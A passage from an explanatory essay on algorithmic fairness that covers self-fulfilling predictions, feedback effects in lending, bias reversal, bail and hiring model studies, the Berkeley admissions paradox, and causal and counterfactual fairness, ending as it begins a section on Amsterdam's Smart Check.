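| Stable model | 65% and 35% | 65% and 35% |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated and would pass an accuracy test. But the bank's own forecasts have widened the gap from 20 to 30 points.

If a bank judged models only by performative risk, measured here as average squared error, it would choose one that makes the gap even larger. That model forecasts repayment rates of 80% and 20% for the two groups, and the actual rates become 70% and 30%. Its forecasts are too extreme, but its error is 0.22, compared with 0.2275 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are less evenly balanced.

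Self-fulfilling predictions are a serious problem for the claim that accuracy justifies a system's use. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stability as a "vacuous guarantee" of good performance in some settings where predictions fulfil themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while still producing predictions that tests of limited complexity cannot tell apart from the true outcomes.

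*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that acting on a prediction can also make it false. A burglary forecast will look wrong if it brings enough patrols to prevent the burglary. A system's accuracy may therefore be high because the system caused harm or low because it prevented harm. Interpreting that accuracy requires some idea of what people did with the forecasts.

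### How a loan changes the next application

A bank can widen a gap even if its forecasts are correct and do not influence repayment. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how loans affect borrowers' later credit scores. Repaying raises a score and defaulting lowers it, while people who get no loan keep the same score on average. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change for a borrower is

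expected change = p × gain from repaying − (1 − p) × loss from defaulting.

Suppose a borrower gains 50 points by repaying a loan and loses 100 by defaulting. A loan then raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, so it lends only if that chance is above 80%. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A meet this standard, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay, borrowers' scores rise by 35 points on average. The average score across the whole group rises by 21 points in B but only seven in A, so the gap grows by 14 points.

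Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a profit-seeking bank does not lower either group's average score if its lending standard is stricter than the point at which borrowers benefit from a loan. In the example, group A is better off than before but further behind the other group.

A rule requiring equal approval rates could narrow or widen the gap. If the bank lends to more people in A who have a 75% chance of repaying, their scores rise by an average of 12.5 points. If it has to lend to people with a 50% chance, their scores fall by an average of 25. Liu and colleagues also considered a rule requiring the bank to approve the same share of each group's eventual repayers. They found that either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The rules are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating that group's chances of repaying,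 because some of the people it rejects are better risks than it thinks.

A bank therefore can't tell from repayment forecasts alone whether a lending policy will narrow the gap. It also needs to know how loans affect borrowers, which is causal knowledge.

Fairer lending may also lower a lender's costs. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) is a theoretical analysis that compares lending policies by their results after applicants' credit scores have changed. Giving more weight to fairness, without reducing any group's approval rate, can reduce costs if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point end up in a less costly state for the lender when accepted than when rejected. But when the analysis measured the lender's loss by its prediction errors, the improvement sometimes came from applicants becoming less likely to repay, so predictions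 could become more accurate without making people better off, as in the performative example.

A lender can also preserve a gap by not lending. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) describes a model in which two groups produce equal average returns, but a mainstream bank wrongly believes that returns from the minority group vary much more. The bank's risk rules forbid lending when the chance of a large loss is too high, so it rejects the whole group. It gets no repayment records from the group and never discovers the mistake. A subprime lender, which charges enough interest to tolerate more risk, serves these borrowers instead.

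In this model, a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee solves the problem by covering enough of the mainstream bank's potential losses for it to start lending. The bank then uses the new records to correct its belief. The trap is an extreme case of selective labels.

### Does the gap stay the same or grow?

Reproduction is the best supported of these effects because investigators found it in systems that institutions used, including the St George's admissions program and the health tool that predicted costs. The case for preservation rests more on reasoning than on field measurements, but the reasoning needs few assumptions, since an institution gets little evidence about the people and places it avoids.

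Whether acting on the predictions widens disparities depends on further conditions. Disparities can widen if an institution concentrates its decisions on the top-ranked cases, if patrols create the records that attract more patrols, or if forecasts change people's prospects. Models and simulations show that these mechanisms can work, but not how often they outweigh deterrence, reports from the public or changes in the economy. The Los Angeles trial didn't find widening, but it didn't rule it out.

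Recent work on systems in use also gives reasons for caution. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of crime mapping, citing PredPol and a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police in England, but it relies on earlier research for the claim. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. The platform's model overestimated risk for women but underestimated it for Black borrowers, who therefore received relatively favourable prices. The audit doesn't test for a feedback loop, but it shows that one can't infer the direction of a model's error from the history of discrimination alone.

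To find out whether a deployed system is widening a gap, an institution would need to measure the gap repeatedly and keep making some decisions without the model. A bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and a police department could send a few patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find with the forecasts. The model would not have helped to create this evidence.

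## Does biased data always make a biased model, and is the model fairer than people?

Critics of predictive systems often say "bias in, bias out", meaning that a model trained on the records of prejudiced people will reproduce their prejudice. Defenders reply that the result depends on how the prejudice entered the records, and that past prejudice sometimes makes a model more lenient towards the group that suffered from it. They also argue that the people a model replaces or advises are biased too, so even a biased model may be an improvement.

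### How prejudiced searches can produce a lenient model

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out the first reply with a mathematical model of police searches. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Labels are selective. The records show whether someone carried contraband only if an officer searched that person.
2. Officers are biased by taste. They judge everyone's risk correctly, but they search members of one group at a lower level of risk than they require for others.
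3. Officers see something that the records leave out, such as how a person behaved.

Suppose people in one half of a group each have a 60% chance of carrying contraband and people in the other half each have a 20% chance, so the rate for the whole group is 40%. Officers can tell the two halves apart by their behaviour, which the records don't mention. Fair officers search people whose risk is at least 50%, so they search only the first half and find contraband in 60% of their searches. Officers biased against the group search anyone in it whose risk is at least 20%, so they search everybody and find contraband in 40% of their searches.

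A model trained on these searches predicts 60% for every member of the group if the officers were fair, and 40% if they were biased. If the police then search anyone with a prediction of at least 50%, they will search the whole group if the model learned from fair officers and nobody in it if the model learned from biased ones. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The 40% figure is the correct rate, because the biased officers searched everyone.

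A developer who chooses a different label gets a different result:

| What the model predicts | Training cases | Prediction after fair searches | Prediction after biased searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People whom officers searched | 60% | 40% |
| A search | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 30% | 40% |

With either of the last two labels, the model *inherits* the bias, because the officers' prejudice raises the group's predicted risk. The last label treats everyone the officers didn't search as if they had carried nothing. A model trained on it would predict the correct 40% for the group that faced biased searches, but only 30% for a second group that behaved identically and met fair officers.

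Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold generally under their assumptions, even if officers' risk estimates contain some random error. They also ran a simulation using records of over four million stops and 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme for 2008 to 2013. They used only the stops that led to a search and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the data. They then treated some of the searches as if they had never happened, and varied the racial mix of the rest to imitate different levels of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, models trained on the contraband label placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk, while models trained on either of the other labels placed more of them there.

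The same reasoning applies to hiring, except that prejudice there produces fewer records of the group rather than more. If managers hold a group to a higher standard but still hire some of its members, those employees will make the group's other applicants look better than they are. A model trained on employees' performance will then recommend more applicants from that group.

Bias reversal depends on all three assumptions. If the records contained everything the officers saw, their prejudice would not change the prediction for any type of person they had searched. If officers planted evidence or ignored it, the label itself would be biased. The results may also differ if officers misjudge the risk because they rely on stereotypes. And if the developer removes the group column and the other features don't reveal group membership, the effect can go in either direction.

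Bias reversal means only that a model trained on the records of an officer prejudiced against a group is more lenient towards that group than a model trained on a fair officer's records would have been. Both models could still be harsher on that group than on other people who are equally risky.

### Which real systems fit?

Bail and credit models usually learn only from released defendants and approved borrowers, so prejudice in those past decisions can lead a model to favor the group that was discriminated against. The lending model that Coots and colleagues audited underestimated risk for Black borrowers, as this reversal would predict, but not for women. The audit doesn't show that biased approvals caused either result.

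Models that learn to imitate past decisions can inherit the bias in them, as the St George's program did. Rambachan and Roth note that developers often use past human decisions as the label when they automate hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The label therefore records whom the employer hired and kept, so the model could inherit the employer's preferences. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it.

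Some medical models fit the last row of the table because their developers count untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often, its members will look healthier than they are.

### Judges and a model in New York

Bail decisions are the best-known test of whether a model decides better than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on defendants whom New York City judges had released, then estimated the effect of jailing people in order of predicted risk. In one simulation, the city could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

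The researchers also found that the city could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Black and Hispanic people make up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, so they would benefit most from a policy that jailed fewer people.

No one knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed, but the model would release, would have offended if released. The researchers estimated these missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This estimate is too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing people that never reached the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem, known as selective labels, as the core difficulty of such comparisons.

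A second comparison avoids much of the problem. New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they can let the model pick ten of them to jail, then compare the other 80 with the strict judge's 80. The model also did better in this comparison, but it only tests the choice of additional defendants to jail and doesn't directly test releasing more people.

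According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

But better predictions did not make treatment more equal. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) built a model in the same way from New York cases between 2008 and 2013, without using race. They measured the gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misbehavior.

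To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers compared 268 judges who had handled 595,186 cases. The more people a judge releases, the more closely those people resemble all defendants. The researchers extended this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everybody, and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested.

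When the model was set to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released, the gap was 7.9 percentage points in favour of white defendants. A simpler statistical model had a gap of 6.7 points. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) gives 4.2 points as its most conservative estimate of the judges' gap. By this measure, the model was less fair than the judges.

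Most of the model's gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was among those who would have misbehaved. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have misbehaved, the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

The judges' smaller gap doesn't prove that they judged people better. Both a perfect forecast and a coin toss would produce no gap, so some of the judges' apparent fairness may come from inconsistency. Rearrest may also be a biased label. Still, these findings weaken the claim that a more accurate model will treat equally risky people more equally. They also show that bias reversal has limits, because this model learned from released defendants, as Rambachan and Roth's argument requires, and still favoured white defendants.

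The New York studies don't contradict each other. A city could use the model to jail far fewer people, keeping many Black defendants out of jail, and still be more likely to release white defendants than equally risky Black defendants.

### What judges do with a score

Courts normally give a model's prediction to a judge, who can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on age and criminal history, recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random.

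The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, with or without the advice. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. Interim data showed no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have caused trouble. The study covered only one county and an old-fashioned scoring tool, so it doesn't refute the New York simulation, but it tested real decisions.

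Albright (2024) found that lenient recommendations to judges increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. One likely reason is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Some judges followed the recommendations much more than others, so two defendants with the same score could still be treated differently.

How judges respond to a risk estimate can also depend on the defendant. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical offenders. Adding a risk estimate reduced the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Even a fair score could therefore lead to less fair sentences.

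In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider literature and found mixed results in studies that compare predictions by people and by models. They also found that risk tools have had at most modest effects on actual bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

### Recruiters and hiring models

In hiring, there is better evidence that AI tools help employers find candidates they like. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. Some of the gain may come from the interview itself, which can reveal things a CV doesn't. The pass rate also measures what employers want and doesn't show whether the selection was fair to different groups.

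Even a model that copies human decisions can sometimes improve on them. Rambachan and Roth cite work by the economist Bo Cowgill showing that this can happen if the human decisions are noisy enough. The effects of a manager's good and bad moods tend to cancel out over thousands of past decisions, and the model learns the pattern that remains, including any prejudice that many managers share.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides a rare comparison of recruiters and a model in daily use. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for candidates to contact. Since 2023 they have first seen a model's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The researchers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each method, they divided the share of women's CVs selected by the share of men's, so a ratio of 1 means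 equal treatment.

The ratio was 0.699 for the model's top recommendations, 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.854 for recruiters who used it. Recruiters who used the list corrected some of its imbalance when they chose from it, and the candidates they then found themselves were even more balanced, at 0.876. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

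The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the job, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the rest. The ratios also cover all available CVs, whether or not the candidates suited the job. The results are therefore only moderate evidence that consulting the model made recruiters fairer. They also suggest that automatically contacting the model's top choices would have favoured men more than the recruiters did.

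### The same mistake at every employer

A model can be more consistent than a group of managers, but then its mistakes are consistent too. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten firms, and each firm's manager has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the managers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten firms instead use the same model, and it wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, all ten firms reject those applicants. Real managers fall somewhere between these two cases, since many share the same prejudices.

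Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Its models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. Some employers used exactly the same model, but even different models often agreed, partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

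The researchers also rescreened 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for every one below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections were about as common in that study as chance would predict. However, the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, and careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data show that rejections by one vendor are correlated, but not how many of them were mistakes.

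### Is discrimination easier to detect in a model?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that models can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about her reasons or not know them. Reading a model's code won't reveal much either, but an investigator can run the model again with one fact about an applicant changed, as Collier did at St George's, examine the training data, and find out which label the developer chose. These checks help her work out whether a gap between groups comes from the label, the features, the training cases or real differences between the applicants.

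As a condition of their argument, Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep a model's training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

In the pymetrics study, the company could rerun its models on the same 939 people, which no one could ask hundreds of managers to do. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier combined all positions and found no worrying racial differences. The overall rates do look similar, since the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions they could test, the models recommended Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than the most successful group, and at less than four-fifths of that group's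 rate. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. The researchers could discover this only because pymetrics had agreed to share its data.

Good records help expose human bias too. Jobindex logs which CVs its recruiters view and whom they contact, so Kaya and Bogers could measure the recruiters' choices as well as the model's. But access to a model doesn't supply missing outcomes. Arnold and colleagues could calculate their bail model's recommendation for any defendant, but they still needed the random assignment of judges to estimate how the model treated equally risky people.

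### Fairer than whom?

A model that is fairer than prejudiced staff may still be very unfair, so "better than people" is a low standard. It still matters if the only choice is between the model and the staff, since rejecting the model would then leave applicants or defendants worse off. But institutions usually have other options. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the label a health tool was trained to predict could remove most of its measured bias, so the old tool could have been a poor choice even if it was fairer than many doctors.

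Institutions can also improve human decisions. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, race-specific release quotas for the New York judges who discriminated most reduced the average gap by 36%, and quotas for all judges practically eliminated it. Such quotas would raise their own legal and moral objections, but comparing today's judges with a single model leaves out all such options.

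## Can the bias be found and repaired without asking about causes?

Repairing a biased decision process requires first establishing that it is biased, which can be hard to do from data alone. In its 1973 graduate admissions, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

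But each department chose its own students. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a summary based on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
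| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because they mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, compared with 7% of the women. If men and women had applied to each department in equal numbers, the same departmental admission rates would have given men an overall rate of 39% and women 43%.

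Peter Bickel and two colleagues, who published the Berkeley figures in 1975, concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole. They thought society had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields long before they applied.

Neither the overall figures nor the department figures settle whether Berkeley discriminated. The records don't show how well qualified the applicants were. If 95% of the women and 62% of the men who applied to department A met its usual standard, the department could have admitted every qualified man while rejecting about one qualified woman in seven. The records also don't show why so few women applied there. They may have preferred other subjects, or they may have heard that the department treated women badly. The university may also have given less money and fewer places to the fields that attracted women, which would not appear in a table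 of individual applicants.

### Two worlds with the same data

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved that auditors cannot answer some questions about discrimination from the data they usually examine. They considered tests that use only the outcome, the protected attribute and the model's score, which include checks of accuracy, calibration and error rates. They constructed two imaginary worlds in which these data are identical but the models work very differently.

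Each world has two groups of equal size, coded A = 1 and A = −1, and an outcome Y that is either good (1) or bad (−1). The outcome is good for 88% of people in group 1 and 12% in group −1.

In the driving-record world, an insurer knows each person's group and has a driving record, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise. Among people with the same outcome, driving records don't differ by group. But group membership still helps to predict the outcome, so the most accurate score uses both:

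R* = A + X₂.

In the income world, a lender knows each person's income, X₃. Incomes are higher on average in group 1, but the chance of a good outcome depends on income alone, so the most accurate score is

R* = X₃.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income so that each combination of outcome, group and score is as common in one world as in the other. In both, a person with score r has a good outcome with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

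Two people, one from each group, both have a score of 1 and therefore an 88% chance of a good outcome. In the income world, they have the same income. In the driving-record world, the person from group 1 has a driving record of 0 and the person from group −1 has a much better record of 2. The insurer has added a point for being in group 1 and deducted a point for being in group −1. Many people would call the insurer's score profiling and the lender's score reasonable, but no test that uses only the outcome, group and score can distinguish the two scores.

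*Equalised odds*, a standard fairness rule, has the same difficulty. It requires that, among people with the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in each group. In the driving-record world, the best score that meets this rule is X₂, so the rule removes the profiling. In the income world, the best such score is X₃ − A, so the rule introduces a group-based adjustment that gives people with the same income different scores.

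Adding the features to the data doesn't help by itself. Even if a file contained group, driving record and income, and income always equaled the sum of the other two, either causal story could still be true.

Given this result, critics can't prove that a model profiles people by pointing to a gap in error rates, and developers can't rule profiling out by showing that the model is accurate and calibrated. Hoffman's death rates were likewise compatible with both his racial explanation and Miller's explanation from living conditions. Defenders who argue that a model only finds correlations therefore can't use test data alone to clear it of discrimination.

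The proof doesn't show that an auditor needs a full theory of why people crash cars or miss payments. An auditor who can rerun the insurer's model with a different entry for group, as Collier did at St George's, will quickly find that it uses group membership. But rerunning the lender's model won't show whether income is a fair basis for the decision, because that depends on what the income column means and how people came to have their incomes.

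Ferrara proposes a more thorough audit for models whose workings are secret. It removes what the task-relevant features can explain from both the model's ranking and the protected attribute, then tests whether any association remains. This avoids some false alarms, but someone has to decide which features are relevant. In the file with all three columns, an auditor who accepted income as relevant would find no remaining association, while one who accepted only the driving record would find a strong one.

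Software that infers causes from data doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied such software to census data on income. It left the direction of two causal links undecided, including the one between gender and occupation, so up to four causal diagrams fitted the data equally well.

They then generated new data from two of these diagrams to test the common advice that dropping features makes a model less fair. With data from one diagram, dropping features often increased the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, by as much as 0.15, but with data from the other it always reduced the gap, by up to 0.13. To choose between the diagrams, a developer would need to know something about gender and work that isn't in the census file.

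### Would the prediction have been different?

If the data can't settle the matter, a developer can state causal assumptions openly and work out what they imply. DeDeo (2016) made an early case for this in *Wrong side of the tracks*, arguing that people justify decisions by giving causes and that the most successful algorithms don't supply any. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a formal rule in *Counterfactual Fairness*, where a prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group.

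In symbols, let A be the protected attribute, X the other features, Ŷ the prediction, and U the background factors that nothing else in the causal model affects. The rule requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The part after the bar describes the actual person. The subscript A←a′ means that the calculation sets her group to a′ and lets the consequences follow.

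For this calculation, the developer infers the person's background factors from her record, changes her group, and recalculates everything her group affects, including the prediction. This differs from changing only the entry for her group, because other entries in her file may change too.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose a person's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A member with X = 3 must have U = 2, so outside the group she would have had X = 2.

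An insurer that deletes race and sets prices by X would charge her more than if she were outside the group. If the insurer includes race, ordinary linear regression bases her price on X − A, which equals U, and U is 2 in either case. Deleting the protected attribute here creates an unfairness that wasn't in the accident records.

A simple way to satisfy the rule is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, but this can exclude many features. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire some members of a group, who then default on their loans. Even a perfect forecast of who will default is unfair under this rule. Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, designed equalised odds so that a perfect forecast always passes. The two approaches differ on whether a lender may act on a real difference that injustice caused, and more data on defaults won't resolve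 that.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal analysis behind counterfactual fairness achieves little. *Demographic parity* is the much simpler requirement that a model give favourable predictions to the same share of each group. According to the paper, every counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial change makes any model with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Two simple methods also outperformed three causal ones on several datasets. If this is right, it somewhat strengthens the defence of systems that only find correlations, because a developer could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a causal diagram.

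But the first of these claims holds only if group membership is statistically independent of the background factors. That independence can fail if, for example, recruiters have already screened one group more strictly, leaving applicants whose backgrounds differ from those of other groups. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee fairness between groups.

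*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) also rejects the comparison. It describes counterfactual fairness as a way of judging an applicant by everything she might have achieved in different circumstances, without being fatalistic about her prospects. It concedes that an admitted student may still be less likely to graduate, because the world remains unfair.

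### Following one path at a time

Counterfactual fairness blocks every effect of group membership on the prediction, while path-specific methods block only the effects that someone judges unfair. The simplest causal diagram for Berkeley has two paths from sex to admission. Sex affects admission along the direct path if a committee treats men and women differently. The other path runs through the choice of department.

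Let Y(s, d) be the admission result for an applicant of sex s who applies to department d, and let D(s) be the department the applicant would choose if his or her sex were s. Then:

- direct effect = E[Y(woman, D(man))] − E[Y(man, D(man))]
- indirect effect = E[Y(man, D(woman))] − E[Y(man, D(man))]

The direct effect changes the applicant's sex but keeps the department a man would have chosen. The indirect effect keeps the committee's treatment of men but changes the department to the one a woman would have chosen. If nothing else influences both the choice of department and admission, the rates for the six departments are enough to calculate both:

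| | With men's choice of departments | With women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Women's admission rates | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The direct effect of being a woman is a gain of 7.0 percentage points, and the indirect effect is a loss of 14.2. These effects don't add up to the total gap of 14.2 points, because women's advantage was mostly in department A, where few of them applied.

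These figures depend on the diagram. If the university favoured residents of California, and residents also preferred certain departments, the calculation would need to account for residence. The size of the indirect effect also doesn't show whether it was unfair. The effect might reflect women's own interests, or departments might have driven women away. A developer who wants to remove only the unfair paths must first decide which paths are unfair.

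### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagram itself. To separate the paths, the analyst must assume *modularity*, meaning that one causal link can change without changing the others. This means treating sex in the Berkeley diagram as a trait that first exists on its own and then causes things such as an interest in English literature.

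Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Being steered towards some subjects and away from others was part of women's social position in 1973. An analyst who removes all such things from the definition of sex is left with bodily features such as chromosomes. But sex discrimination is distinctively wrong because of what those features mean socially, and the diagram separates the features from that meaning.

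*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, applies the argument to race. Asking what an employer would have done if a worker had been of another race "and everything else had been the same" treats race as little more than skin colour. The post also points out that path-specific methods assume the causal diagram is known.

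One reply is that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it. Scientists can explain the tides by the moon without being able to move it, and Pearl argues that a causal model needs only to describe how one thing responds to another. This addresses the objection that race and sex can't be causes because no experimenter could assign them, but not the objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that the trait and its supposed effects are separate things.

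A more practical reply is to study what the decision-maker sees. Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can change the name on a CV and count the invitations to interview. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake, since the researcher still has to decide what a name signals. The experiment can still show that an employer reacts to the name, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know.

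Their objection therefore seems weakest against experiments on a model and strongest against claims about the life a person would have led. Collier didn't need a theory of race to find that a program scored the same application differently after he changed two entries. But a bank needs a great deal of theory to estimate the income a Black applicant would have had if she had been white. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that the analyst must first choose which imagined worlds to compare with the actual one.

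Comparing people who are alike in other respects can miss part of the effect of race. In an analysis of COMPAS risk scores, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared Black defendants with other defendants who were similar in characteristics such as criminal history. The Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, and the researchers concluded that race caused the difference. But if police arrest Black people more readily, some of the effect of race is already in their criminal histories. Comparing people with similar histories leaves that part out of the estimate, even if the method is otherwise sound.

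### When a fairness rule recovers the right answer

A developer can try to repair a model without a causal diagram by adding a fairness rule to ordinary training. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can work surprisingly well. They used *equal opportunity*, a weaker version of equalised odds that requires the model to select the same share of the people with the favourable label in each group.

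In the invented hiring example, the managers hired 400 of the 500 qualified people in group A but only 200 of the 500 in group B. The model with the group column selected all of these past hires in A and none in B, which violates equal opportunity.

Suppose instead that the model selects a share t of the qualified people in both groups. In A, it then disagrees with the managers about 100t people they rejected and 400(1 − t) people they hired. In B, the figures are 300t and 200(1 − t). The total number of disagreements is

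400t + 600(1 − t) = 600 − 200t,

which is lowest when t = 1. The model that best fits the prejudiced decisions, subject to the rule, hires everyone who is qualified. A firm that cares only about finding good workers would therefore have a reason to impose the fairness rule.

The proof assumes that the groups have the same true share of qualified people and that prejudice affects the qualified members of group B at random. The prejudice also can't be too strong. If the managers had hired only 50 of the 500 qualified people in B, the number of disagreements would be 450 + 100t, and the best model under the rule would hire nobody.

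The repair can fail completely when the prejudice depends on another feature. Suppose the managers hired all 50 qualified people in B who lived in district 1 and none of the 450 who lived in district 2. A model could then hire every qualified person in A and only those 50 in B. It would select all the past hires in both groups, and so satisfy equal opportunity, while rejecting 90% of the qualified people in B.

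The equal opportunity rule doesn't refer to causes, but a developer who expects it to correct biased labels is assuming something about how the managers decided, which the developer can't check from the labels. Kusner and colleagues warn that the rule won't remedy unfairness if the people in the training data never had equal opportunities. Blum and Stangl show that there are exceptions, but a developer needs outside evidence to know whether a particular dataset is one of them.

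Later tests also give reasons for caution. Monjezi and colleagues examined two well-known methods that adjust a model's predictions after training. One of them, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, uses different cut-offs for different groups. In most cases, the methods' effect on fairness changed when the researchers slightly altered the causal diagram behind the data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

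Amsterdam tried to repair Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the project in 2025. The city took more care than most institutions do. It consulted outside experts, left gender, nationality and age out of the model, and tested it for bias before using it on anyone.

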